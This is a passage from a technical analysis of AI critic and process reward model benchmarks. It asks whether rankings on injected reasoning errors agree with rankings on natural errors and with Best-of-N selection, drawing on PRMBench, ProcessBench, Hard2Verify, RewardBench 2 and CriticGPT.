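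Rankings on one set of injected errors also poorly predict rankings on another. For the five PRMs, rho between the main PRMBench and its biology version is 0.30, and the chemistry version gives the same value. In both sciences, Math-Shepherd rises from last place to second. The resulting order is close to the one on OlympiadBench's natural errors, with a rho of 0.90. With so few models, this could easily be a coincidence, but it does suggest that moving PRMs away from the familiar competition problems can change their ranking even when the errors are still injected.

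### Harder proofs and newer critics

ProcessBench's solutions come from fairly weak models, so the agreement may not extend to errors by stronger models, like those in Hard2Verify. Five critics have scores on both Hard2Verify and PRMBench. Rho between their PRMBench scores and their Hard2Verify F1 is 0.90 for locating the first error and 0.70 for judging single steps.

With five critics and no ties, a rho of 0.90 means one reversed pair out of ten and a rho of 0.70 means two. A difference of one pair is too small to interpret, even though one might have expected PRMBench to have the higher correlation because it also scores single steps. These five critics can show little more than that the ranking on injected errors doesn't break down on much harder material.

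The current PRMBench results also include critics from early 2025 that are missing from the original ProcessBench table. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has a PRMScore of 67.8. Of two PRMs from the Qwen team, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 65.5 and its 72B version scores 68.2, the highest of any PRM on the benchmark. Adding these critics to the nine would require ProcessBench scores measured in the same way as the originals, because scores from a different set-up could create additional reversals.

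Nine critics are now crowded near the top of PRMBench, with PRMScores between 65.1 and 68.8, while the human volunteers whom Song and colleagues tested reached 83.8. Small details of the test can reorder critics this close together. Song and colleagues gave prompted models two worked examples, and GPT-4o scored 66.8. With one example it scored 68.2, which would move it past DeepSeek-R1. To save money, they also tested o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on only 394 of the 6,216 items, so those two scores are noisier than the rest. Someone looking for a strong critic would choose from this group, but a correlation computed within it would mostly reflect test details and sampling noise.

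### What else differs besides the errors

A clean test of error origin would score the same critics, with the same rules, on natural and injected errors in the same models' solutions to the same problems. The comparison between PRMBench and ProcessBench changes nearly all of these conditions. Restricting it to MATH problems partly controls for difficulty, but the source of the solutions and the scoring still differ.

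According to Zheng and colleagues, one model wrote the PRM800K solutions that PRMBench starts from, while twelve wrote those in ProcessBench. Some of the critics also helped make the tests. GPT-4o, which wrote PRMBench's errors and labels, ranks second of the nine critics on that benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-72B wrote 371 of the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench and later checked them as a critic. If a model finds its own kind of error easier or harder to spot, that would add to or mask any effect of injection.

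The two teams also ran the critics differently. Zheng and colleagues sampled each open general model eight times and used the majority answer, but sampled GPT-4o and o1-mini only once. Voting usually removes some careless mistakes, so QwQ and Qwen2.5-Math-72B may have an advantage on ProcessBench that they lacked on PRMBench. PRMBench ranks these same two models too low in all three consistent reversals.

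The PRMBench paper gives enough detail to isolate the effect of the scoring formula. Its smaller table reports six critics' accuracy on correct steps and on wrong steps. Pandit and colleagues use the harmonic mean of these two accuracies as their step-level score, so their score can be compared with PRMBench's own for the same verdicts on the same items.

| Critic | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps flagged | PRMScore | Harmonic mean |
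|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 89.0% | 49.8% | 68.8 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 79.1% | 48.4% | 60.5 | 60.1 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 60.0 | 34.7 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% | 54.2 | 22.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (old run) | 30.1% | 79.7% | 36.2 | 43.7 |

Rho between the last two columns is 0.77, lower than the 0.83 between PRMBench and ProcessBench. Changing the scoring formula on the same errors and verdicts reorders these six critics about as much as switching benchmarks reorders the nine. GPT-4o overtakes Gemini 2.0 Thinking, a Google reasoning model. The two ReasonEval models differ by half a point on PRMScore but by 25 points on the harmonic mean, because the smaller one accepts nearly everything.

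The old Skywork run, last by a wide margin on PRMScore, moves up to fourth. That run seems to be obsolete, so it is fairer to leave it out, which gives a rho of 0.90 for the remaining five. With or without it, the formula alone may reverse the order of a critic that accepts too much and one that rejects too much. The published scores for the nine critics cannot be converted the same way, because the smaller table covers only three of them, including the old Skywork run.

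## Which models change places, and why?

The table below lists four cases from the published scores. Three compare PRMBench with ProcessBench, and one of these takes two rows because Math-Shepherd swaps places with both RLHFlow models. The last row compares PRMBench with Hard2Verify's F1 for single steps.

| Ahead on injected errors | Ahead on natural errors | Lead, injected | Lead, natural | Standard error, natural |
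|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | QwQ-32B-Preview | 1.5 | 29.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.2 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Math-Shepherd-7B | 7.4 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Math-Shepherd-7B | 7.2 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 2.7 | 6.9 | at least 3.7 |

The standard error is how much a lead would typically change with new test items of the same kind. The values here are calculated from the published accuracies and item counts, treating the two critics' results as independent. A lead under two standard errors could easily be luck, so the comparisons between Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow-Mistral and between the two Qwen PRMs are inconclusive. QwQ's two leads are far too large to be explained by the choice of test items.

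PRMBench has so many steps that item noise in a lead is only about 0.3 to 0.6 points, depending on how correlated the verdicts within a solution are. Even Skywork-PRM-7B's lead of 1.5 points is therefore probably not due to which items were sampled. But it is about as large as the 1.4 points GPT-4o gained when its prompt had one worked example instead of two, so I would treat it as a tie in practice.

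### QwQ gets eight attempts

QwQ's ProcessBench score of 71.5 comes from a majority vote over eight sampled answers, while GPT-4o answered once. Zheng and colleagues also ran the open models with greedy decoding, which produces a single answer by always choosing the most probable next piece of text. QwQ's score differs greatly between the two methods.

| Critic and set-up | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
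|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, vote over eight | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| QwQ, one greedy answer | 70.9 | 56.3 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o, one greedy answer | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, best cut-off for each subset | 70.8 | 54.4 | 27.1 | 23.1 | 43.9 |

When each model gives one greedy answer, GPT-4o beats QwQ on all four subsets, by 12.8 points on average. GPT-4o also ranks above QwQ on PRMBench, so this reversal disappears even though the errors haven't changed.

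Voting would probably not put GPT-4o back ahead of QwQ. Two comparable general models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each gained just under three points from voting. A similar gain would put GPT-4o at about 65, still below QwQ's 71.5. The order of these two critics on natural errors therefore seems to depend on how a developer runs them.

QwQ's gain of 22.4 points is unusual. With greedy decoding, it accepted fewer correct solutions and also located fewer errors, so it was not simply stricter. Reasoning models sometimes repeat themselves under greedy decoding and never reach a usable answer, which may have happened here. If so, 49.1 underestimates how QwQ would score with a single sampled answer, and a fair comparison would show a gap with GPT-4o smaller than 12.8 points.

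Most of QwQ's lead over Skywork-PRM-7B in the same table comes from voting. Replacing the vote with one greedy answer cuts the lead from 29.4 points to 7.0. Restricting the comparison to MATH, the source of PRMBench's problems, cuts it to 2.7, with a standard error of about 2.3. So the two models are close to tied on natural errors in MATH problems, as they are on PRMBench.

This argument depends on QwQ also having answered once per item on PRMBench. If it used voting there too, the gap on MATH would be 25.1 points and the reversal would still be unexplained.

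### Harder problems and the cut-off

Problem difficulty accounts for a smaller part of QwQ's lead, but it severely affects Skywork-PRM-7B, whose F1 falls from 70.8 on grade-school problems to 22.9 on OlympiadBench. The share of errors it locates drops from 61.8% to 17.9%, and the share of correct solutions it accepts drops from 82.9% to 31.9%.

A cut-off tuned on GSM8K could cause this. Zheng and colleagues checked by giving each subset its own best cut-off, which raised Skywork-PRM-7B's average by only 1.8 points. With the new cut-off on OlympiadBench, the model accepted 48.1% of the correct solutions but still located only 18.9% of the errors. Its scores for good and bad steps apparently overlap too much for any cut-off to separate them.

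Cut-offs can matter much more elsewhere. Song and colleagues report Math-Shepherd's score for every step of one altered solution that computes a product of four cosine terms. PRMBench labels 8 of the 16 steps wrong. Most good steps score between 76 and 88, and most wrong steps score between 64 and 79.

With a cut-off of 50, Math-Shepherd gets 8 of the 16 steps right, which matches the published accuracy. A cut-off of 75 would give 13 out of 16. This is only one item, and choosing the cut-off after seeing the labels inflates the accuracy, but it shows that a PRM can rank steps fairly well and still misjudge many of them. A ranking by PRMScore therefore partly measures how well the cut-off was set.

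### Math-Shepherd against the RLHFlow models

Math-Shepherd and the RLHFlow models behave in opposite ways on PRMBench. The PRMBench paper's appendix gives all nine critics' accuracy on correct steps and on wrong steps, so they can also be rescored by the harmonic mean of the two.

| PRM | Correct steps accepted, PRMBench | Wrong steps flagged, PRMBench | PRMScore | Harmonic mean | Correct solutions accepted, OlympiadBench | Errors located, OlympiadBench |
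|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 51.5% | 61.1% | 47.0 | 55.9 | 71.1% | 15.0% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 90.2% | 17.9% | 54.4 | 29.9 | 43.1% | 8.2% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% | 54.2 | 22.9 | 51.0% | 10.1% |

The RLHFlow models accept nearly every step. PRMScore penalizes this less than the harmonic mean does, as it did with ReasonEval-7B. Switching to the harmonic mean puts Math-Shepherd far ahead of both RLHFlow models, so the formula alone is enough to produce this reversal.

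I doubt the harmonic mean is the main cause, though, because ProcessBench uses it on every subset and both RLHFlow models still beat Math-Shepherd on MATH by about four points. Math-Shepherd leads both only on the two Olympiad-level subsets, by 7 to 11 points, which is well beyond item noise, so difficulty fits the pattern better.

The two benchmarks' rankings also agree less when all nine critics are rescored with the harmonic mean, so that both benchmarks use the same kind of formula. The change removes Math-Shepherd's two reversals but creates five new ones, raising the total from six to nine. Three of the new reversals place Math-Shepherd too high, above QwQ, Qwen2.5-Math-72B and Skywork-PRM-1.5B.

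The RLHFlow models accept at least 90% of correct steps on PRMBench but reject about half of the correct Olympiad solutions. These figures are compatible because a critic accepts a solution only if it accepts every step, and correct OlympiadBench solutions average 8.7 steps. If false alarms were independent, a critic that accepted 90% of correct steps would accept about 40% of such solutions. A false alarm before the first error also makes the critic fail on an erroneous solution, because ProcessBench gives credit only for locating that error exactly.

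Math-Shepherd's figures are harder to reconcile. It accepts 51.5% of correct steps in PRMBench but 71.1% of complete Olympiad solutions. If it accepted each step independently at the PRMBench rate, it would accept almost no complete solutions. One likely reason for the gap is that most correct steps in PRMBench are in solutions that also contain an error. Math-Shepherd was trained to estimate whether a step leads to the correct final answer, so it may reject many of the steps after a mistake, including ones that PRMBench labels correct. Its score of 86.1 on PRMBench's category of fully correct solutions supports this explanation.

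But the RLHFlow models were trained in roughly the same way and do not show the same behaviour, so the training method can't be the whole explanation. Different cut-offs for Math-Shepherd in the two evaluations might also contribute.

### Two sizes of one Qwen PRM

On PRMBench, the 72B version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM flags 38.7% of wrong steps and the 7B version flags 30.6%, while both accept similar shares of correct steps. The 72B version scores higher under PRMScore and would also score higher under the harmonic mean of these two rates, by 54.8 to 46.3. The difference in scoring formula therefore cannot explain why it scores lower than the 7B version on Hard2Verify.

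It loses on only one of the three tasks there.

| Hard2Verify Balanced F1 | 72B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Judging single steps | 35.5 | 42.4 |
| Judging whole answers | 64.9 | 57.6 |
| Locating the first error | 37.3 | 32.5 |

For each PRM, Pandit and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the highest harmonic mean of all three scores. The published results give a harmonic mean of 42.6 for the larger model and 41.8 for the smaller one, so the two are nearly tied on the measure used to choose the cut-offs.

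Their step scores differ because the smaller PRM was a little stricter. It flagged 28.0% of wrong steps and accepted 87.1% of correct ones, while the larger PRM flagged 22.1% and accepted 89.5%. A slightly stricter cut-off for the larger model might reverse the order again but lower its scores somewhat on the other two tasks.

The test is also small. Judging from the percentages for these two PRMs, the sample appears to be 100 answers containing 393 wrong steps, of which the smaller PRM flagged 110 and the larger one 87. Hard2Verify labels every step that builds on an error as wrong, so wrong steps come in runs that a critic will often accept or reject together. The true standard error is therefore larger than 3.7 points.

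The larger model's advantage on whole answers is also uncertain, since it accepted 10 of the 18 fully correct answers and the smaller model accepted 8. I would not conclude anything about injected errors or model size from this reversal.

### Redundant steps are not the cause

The category scores don't support the explanation that critics good at spotting padding rank higher on PRMBench, which counts redundant and circular steps as errors, than on ProcessBench.

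Song and colleagues group four of their error types under "soundness": contradicted facts, contradictory steps, rules from the wrong domain and overconfident falsehoods. Ranking the nine critics by soundness alone leaves their order unchanged, except that the two RLHFlow models tie at 57.5. All six reversals between PRMBench and ProcessBench remain.

The individual cases are consistent with this. On redundant steps, QwQ scores 57.2, GPT-4o 57.0 and Skywork-PRM-7B 56.4, so neither of QwQ's rivals has an advantage in this category. On redundant and circular steps taken together, Math-Shepherd scores 47.1, about the same as the RLHFlow models at 46.7 and 47.6. Its deficit comes from other categories, including soundness, where it trails them by 11.8 points.

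The recount is not a perfect test, because useless but true steps also appear among the soundness items. In the cosine problem, GPT-4o changed the solution to use the formula for a sum of sines, where the problem needs a product. In PRMBench, the step that states this formula counts as wrong, although the formula is a valid identity. Gemini 2.0 Thinking accepted the step and lost credit for it. ProcessBench's annotators might well have marked such steps as correct until a false statement appeared. Finding out how common these labels are would require reading many items.

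One reversal outside the four cases looks more like a possible effect of injection. Skywork-PRM-1.5B beats Qwen2.5-Math-72B by 3.7 points on PRMBench but loses to it on every ProcessBench subset, even when the Qwen model gives only one greedy answer. Locating the first error should be harder than flagging wrong steps, yet Qwen2.5-Math-72B locates 34.3% of first errors on ProcessBench's MATH problems with one greedy answer and flags only 15.9% of wrong steps on PRMBench.

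Redundancy doesn't explain the difference, since the model catches only 13.1% of the steps that contradict established fact. It may have unusual difficulty detecting GPT-4o's insertions, or perform poorly when prompted to score every step, but the published results can't separate these explanations. The reversal on MATH is small with greedy decoding (50.4 to 48.0) and within item noise.

### Near-ties can hide large gaps

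Critics with almost the same PRMScore can differ greatly on natural errors, whether or not they change places.

| Pair | PRMScores | Natural-error scores | Natural-error test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini and GPT-4o | 68.8, 66.8 | 87.9, 61.9 | ProcessBench |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.5, 65.1 | 32.5, 8.4 | Hard2Verify, first error |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and DeepSeek-R1 | 68.2, 67.8 | 35.5, 62.3 | Hard2Verify, single steps |

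Voting doesn't explain the gap between o1-mini and GPT-4o, because each model answered once. Harder problems widen the gap, but the two are already 14 points apart on grade-school problems. Someone who looked only at PRMBench might reasonably choose the cheaper model, which scores 26 points lower on ProcessBench.

DeepSeek-R1 and the larger Qwen PRM have nearly the same PRMScore but do well on different kinds of error. DeepSeek-R1 scores 63.0 on redundant steps, against 50.4 for the PRM, while the PRM scores 73.7 on steps that contradict established fact, against 68.2 for DeepSeek-R1. Dropping the redundancy items would therefore raise the PRM relative to DeepSeek-R1, even though the PRM is much weaker on Hard2Verify. DeepSeek-R1's category scores are rough, though, because they come from the small subset of items.

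PRMScore compresses differences between critics partly because it is the average of two F1 scores, one on correct steps and one on wrong steps. The F1 on correct steps is between 86.9 and 91.5 for all six critics in the table. Most of the variation is in the F1 on wrong steps, and averaging roughly halves it.

ProcessBench has the opposite effect, since one false alarm can make a critic's verdict on a whole solution wrong. Two critics that accept 95% and 98% of correct steps differ by three points at the step level. If their false alarms were independent, they would accept 66% and 85% of correct eight-step solutions.

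## Does a high rank on injected errors mean better selection among real solutions?

Developers often use a critic to get better answers, without needing to know where the errors are. In Best-of-N, a model writes N solutions to a problem, the critic scores each one, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. A program then compares that solution's final answer with the known answer. The critic's selection score is the share of problems for which the kept solution has the right answer. Any errors in the solutions are natural, and the test takes little work because nobody has to find them.

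A PRM scores single steps, so the developer has to combine the step scores into one score per solution. Song and colleagues multiply them, which favours short solutions. Eight steps that each score 0.95 give a product of 0.66, and sixteen give 0.44. Best-of-N needs no cut-off because only the order of the solutions matters, so a PRM that scores every step too low can still choose well.

The choice of critic can affect the result only on problems where some of the N answers are right and others are wrong.

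### Seven PRMs choosing among QwQ's solutions

Song and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from QwQ-32B-Preview and had PRMs choose among them. The main text of their paper reports results for seven PRMs on two sets of problems.

| PRM | PRMScore | Selection, MATH | Selection, OlympiadBench | Selection, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 88.0 | 58.7 | 73.4 |
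| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 90.0 | 60.1 | 75.1 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 87.0 | 58.4 | 72.7 |
| MATHMinos-7B | 54.2 | 88.3 | 59.1 | 73.7 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 54.2 | 87.6 | 58.5 | 73.0 |
| Llemma-PRM800k-7B | 52.0 | 87.4 | 58.3 | 72.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 88.6 | 60.0 | 74.3 |

The published Somers' D between PRMScore and average selection is -0.05, so a developer apparently can't use PRMBench to tell which of these PRMs selects best. In the rounded table, 10 pairs of PRMs are in the same order on both measures, 10 are reversed, and MATHMinos and RLHFlow tie on PRMScore, which would give a Somers' D of zero. When PRMScore is computed from its two F1 scores, RLHFlow is ahead by about 0.1, which adds an eleventh reversal and gives $-1/21 = -0.05$.

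Five of the reversals involve Math-Shepherd. It has the lowest PRMScore of the seven models but the second-best selection score, ahead of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 74.3 to 73.4. Without Math-Shepherd, Somers' D is 0.20.

A developer who chose the PRM with the highest PRMScore would take the Qwen model and lose 1.7 points relative to Skywork. A random choice would lose 1.5 points on average.

The appendix has a larger version of the experiment, with 13 PRMs and two more sets of problems (GSM8K and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test). In this version, Somers' D is 0.28, with 49 pairs of PRMs in the same order and 27 reversed, and it rises to 0.45 without Math-Shepherd. The PRM with the highest PRMScore, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, is 0.2 points below the best selector, while a PRM picked at random would be about 1.0 points below on average. The headline figure of -0.05 is the less favourable of the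 paper's two results and comes from only seven models. With that few, chance alone moves Somers' D by about 0.3 in either direction.

### Selection scores that barely differ

The seven selection scores have a standard deviation of 0.81 points, compared with 6.40 for the PRMScores. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that PRMBench distinguishes better between models, but a wider spread doesn't show that the order is right. Differences in how well the models' cut-offs were set could also spread out the scores. The narrow spread makes the selection ranking fragile. Llemma and ReasonEval are 0.1 points apart and swap places between MATH and OlympiadBench.

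A second experiment in the appendix suggests that many critics are little better than chance at selecting among QwQ's solutions. In it, 13 general models judged solutions to 200 problems from each of the four sets. MetaMath-13B, an older open model, flags 6.3% of the wrong steps on PRMBench and 5.6% of the correct ones, so it barely distinguishes between them. Yet its selection score was 80.9, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, which flags 57.2% of the wrong steps, scored 80.4. Picking a solution at random would probably also score about 81, though Song and colleagues don't report that baseline.

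Somers' D for these judges is -0.15. Gemini 2.0 Thinking leads on both measures, with a selection score of 83.9, and the other twelve judges score between 80.4 and 82.2. The standard error of a difference between two judges could be as large as 1.8 points, the entire range of those twelve, but it is probably somewhat smaller because judges often pick the same solution.

Song and colleagues do report a baseline of majority voting, which keeps the most common answer. Its score of 71.8% on MATH looks oddly low, as the worst of the seven PRMs gets 87.0% and majority voting normally improves on a single sample. Perhaps the program counted one answer written in two ways as two votes, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to check.

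QwQ may have been too strong for this test. At least one of its eight solutions was right on 96.2% of the MATH problems, and on many problems most of the eight were probably right. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in measuring how well reward models select. Malik and colleagues first tried strong generators, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but too many of the 16 samples per problem were correct, and the reward models' scores on different tasks did not correlate even with each other. Those correlations became high after they switched to a weaker generator.

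### Right answers from wrong steps

Best-of-N also rewards choosing solutions with correct final answers, even when their reasoning contains errors. Suppose two solutions each contain a false step, but only one reaches the right answer. A critic that checks steps should reject both, but best-of-N gives credit only for preferring the one with the right answer. Correct answers reached through false steps are common on hard problems, as ProcessBench's annotators found when they read Olympiad-level solutions.

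The Qwen team encountered this while developing its own PRMs. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares PRMs trained on labels from human annotators, a language model acting as judge, and Monte Carlo estimation, testing them on ProcessBench and Best-of-8. Monte Carlo estimation, the method used for Math-Shepherd, labels a step by how often completions from that point reach the right answer.

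| Source of the training labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Selection, average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Monte Carlo, the Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |

The top three are in the opposite order on the two tests. Of the six pairs, three are in the same order on both tests and three are reversed, so agreement is as poor as in PRMBench's experiment, even though ProcessBench uses natural errors. Results on natural errors can therefore also correlate poorly with Best-of-N.

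The selection differences are small here too. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on human labels has an F1 of 50.7 and the one trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels has 19.4, yet their selection scores are 44.0 and 43.6. Most of the Monte Carlo model's one-point lead in average selection score comes from Minerva Math, where it is ahead by 4.8 points. Majority voting scored 66.2 on average, better than any of the four PRMs.

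Zhang and colleagues argue that Monte Carlo labels teach a PRM to predict whether a solution will reach the correct answer, when it should judge whether the current step is correct. Best-of-N directly rewards predicting the outcome. They also found that existing PRMs often give their lowest step score to the final answer, which suggests that these models partly judge the outcome.

This could explain Math-Shepherd's good selection score. Another possible reason is that Best-of-N has no cut-off. Math-Shepherd's many false alarms lower its PRMScore, but they do no harm in Best-of-N if better solutions still get higher products. The published scores can't separate the two explanations.

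The larger selection experiment includes all five PRMs from the earlier comparison of PRMBench and ProcessBench. For these five, rho with selection is 0.90 for ProcessBench and 0.40 for PRMBench, so natural errors look like the better predictor. Zhang and colleagues report that their released PRMs locate errors on ProcessBench better than other open models, so Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B can be added in first place on that benchmark. Rho then falls to 0.37 for ProcessBench and 0.03 for PRMBench. The difference between the benchmarks comes entirely from Math-Shepherd, because both rank the other five PRMs identically. Song and colleagues single out Math-Shepherd's win over the Qwen model in selection as inconsistent with PRMBench, but it is equally inconsistent with ProcessBench.

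### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Researchers have studied whether benchmark scores predict later results more thoroughly for ordinary reward models, which give one score to a whole response. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four, in areas such as factuality, mathematics and safety. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and Best-of-N selection among 16 responses. Some of the benchmark's wrong responses are natural and some were written on instruction, so the result isn't about injected errors alone. It shows that a benchmark can predict Best-of-N performance when selecting among the generator's responses can improve the result.

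Very weak models help raise that correlation. Malik and colleagues give full results for 17 reward models, including a few they trained on reversed preferences. Rho between benchmark score and selection performance is 0.79 for all 17 models and 0.67 without the three lowest scorers.

They also used the 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the model so its responses get higher rewards. Rho between the benchmark score and the trained model's performance is -0.04. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the trained model's average from 54.1 to only 54.5. Another, with a benchmark score of 49.8, raised it to 60.2.

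The first of these reward models was built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, and the second on the same Tulu model that PPO was training. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the model it trains, and they advise developers to copy the recipe of a top-ranked reward model instead of using that reward model itself. Among the nine reward models with the right lineage and training data and at least moderate benchmark scores, results after PPO differed by only 1.2 points, so there was little difference for the benchmark to predict.

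Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied this question in a more controlled way in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from one base model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes. For each of the 90 resulting pairs, they could measure how often the substitute agreed with the standard and how much performance was lost by optimizing for the substitute.

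The correlation (rho) between a reward model's accuracy and the later result was 0.75 for Best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. These correlations may be high because the reward models shared a design and differed mainly in how many labels were wrong.

Tests predicted performance much better when they matched the intended use. For Best-of-N on mathematics prompts, the result correlated with accuracy on mathematics at a rho of 0.61, but with accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts at only 0.24 to 0.34. Wen and colleagues also varied the quality of the responses in the test. The most predictive tests for Best-of-N compared middling responses with poor ones, while those for PPO compared very good responses with middling ones. A set of injected errors might therefore predict performance in one use but not another, depending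 on how bad the altered solutions are compared with those the critic will see.

### FormalRewardBench and the missing training runs

The proof assistant Lean is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by its rules. Developers use its result as a reward in training, but a proof that fails at the last step gets the same zero reward as a hopeless one. In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) want reward models that can give partial credit, and a way to compare them without expensive training runs.

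Their benchmark has 250 pairs of a correct and an incorrect proof, 50 for each of five kinds of injection:

- one small change to a correct proof
- comments that defend a wrong proof
- Python code in place of a Lean proof
- a mistake typical of language models
- a long, elaborate proof that is wrong

Claude Opus 4.5 produced the altered material. Lean confirmed that the incorrect proofs fail, except for the Python ones, which it cannot check. The commented proofs combine natural errors, from failed attempts by proving models, with injected comments.

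Ulusan and colleagues ranked 26 models in two ways. Each model either scored each proof separately or compared the two proofs, where it had to choose the correct one whichever came first. Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the errors, came first in both rankings, with 70.1% and 59.8%. The rank correlation (rho) between the two rankings is 0.77, and Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from fourth place to seventeenth.

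The ranking also depends on which errors are injected. In direct comparisons, Selene-1-70B, a model trained to judge responses, beats GPT-5.2 by 44.4% to 39.7%. Selene gets 96% of the Python pairs right and GPT-5.2 gets 38%, though these pairs require little more than recognizing the wrong programming language. On the other four kinds of error, GPT-5.2 leads by 37.0% to 31.5%.

Ulusan and colleagues did not test whether their ranking predicts training results, and they call whether benchmark gains carry over to training an open question. Testing this would require training the same prover with several of the ranked reward models and comparing how many new theorems it proves with each. RewardBench 2 failed to predict PPO results, which is a good reason to run that test before using the ranking to choose a reward model.

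## What did studies find that gave the same critics both kinds of error?

A study that tests the same critics on both kinds of error can control for more differences than a comparison of PRMBench with ProcessBench. Of the five studies below, only Self-Correction Bench reports both scores for enough models to give a useful rank correlation (0.66 across 14 models). OpenAI's CriticGPT study has fewer critics, and two of them appear to swap ranks between injected and natural errors. The other three studies, on clinical agents, radiology reports and scientific papers, score too few critics on natural errors to rank them.

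### CriticGPT on inserted and detected bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write review comments on code. They tested critics on Python answers that ChatGPT had given to real requests. For the injected errors, contractors added subtle bugs to answers and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. For the natural errors, the researchers chose answers that a rater had marked down during ordinary ChatGPT training work and had clearly explained what was wrong with.

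The natural and inserted bugs are both in code from the same model, and the people rating the critiques saw a description of the known bug in both cases. But the inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. A person had already caught every natural bug, so that set excludes bugs that people miss. For each inserted bug, contractors were supposed to check that a language model missed it in at least one of three attempts.

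The full CriticGPT system ranked first on both inserted and natural bugs. On inserted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and they preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT. On natural bugs, which a person had already caught, they preferred CriticGPT to human reviewers 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT 62.7% of the time. Under the Elo model that McAleese and colleagues fit to such preferences, these rates would put ChatGPT and the human reviewers almost level, although ChatGPT was clearly ahead on inserted bugs. The gap probably narrowed partly because bugs that one person has caught are easier for other people to catch.

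The apparent reversal involves CriticGPT without its search step. The full system writes 28 candidate critiques and uses a reward model to choose one, with a bonus for longer critiques. Without this search, CriticGPT still missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to match it. On detected bugs, however, this version could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, meaning its critiques more often left out a serious problem.

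McAleese and colleagues say this version was trained mostly on inserted bugs and had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them. They also note that it was more cautious, making fewer false claims but finding less, and that it had received less training than ChatGPT. Compared with a ChatGPT model trained on a similar budget, it made fewer false claims and had better coverage on the detected bugs. The reversal could therefore be due to the training budget as much as the origin of the bugs.

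The comparison also uses a different measure for each kind of bug. For inserted bugs, it uses the share of critiques that mention the known bug. For detected bugs, it uses the share that miss no serious problem. A critic that finds the known bug but overlooks another serious one does well on the first measure and badly on the second. The detected bugs had written descriptions, so the first measure would have worked for both sets.

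Other parts of the ranking were stable across both sets. The less-trained ChatGPT scored below all the other models, and adding the search generally improved a critic. Most of the results appear only as points on charts, and many of the points show one model with different search settings, so a rank correlation over them would be weak evidence about critics that differ in design.

McAleese and colleagues also looked for natural errors that people had missed by running CriticGPT without search on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check, second raters without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. On hard competition programming problems, where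 a test suite identified the wrong solutions, an early critic did not significantly help people tell right solutions from wrong ones. These experiments show how much performance on "natural errors" can depend on who or what found the errors, though neither ranks several critics.

### Fourteen models on Self-Correction Bench

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether a model that has been given an error still reaches the right answer. This measures correction rather than critique. A model can get full credit by ignoring the flawed work and solving the problem from scratch, but it gets no credit for noticing the wrong step if it can't solve the problem.

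The benchmark has three sets of errors:

- SCLI5 has 286 trivial errors, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 grade-school solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake that leads to a wrong answer.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 solutions with genuine model errors, taken from the same public dataset that PRMBench started from.

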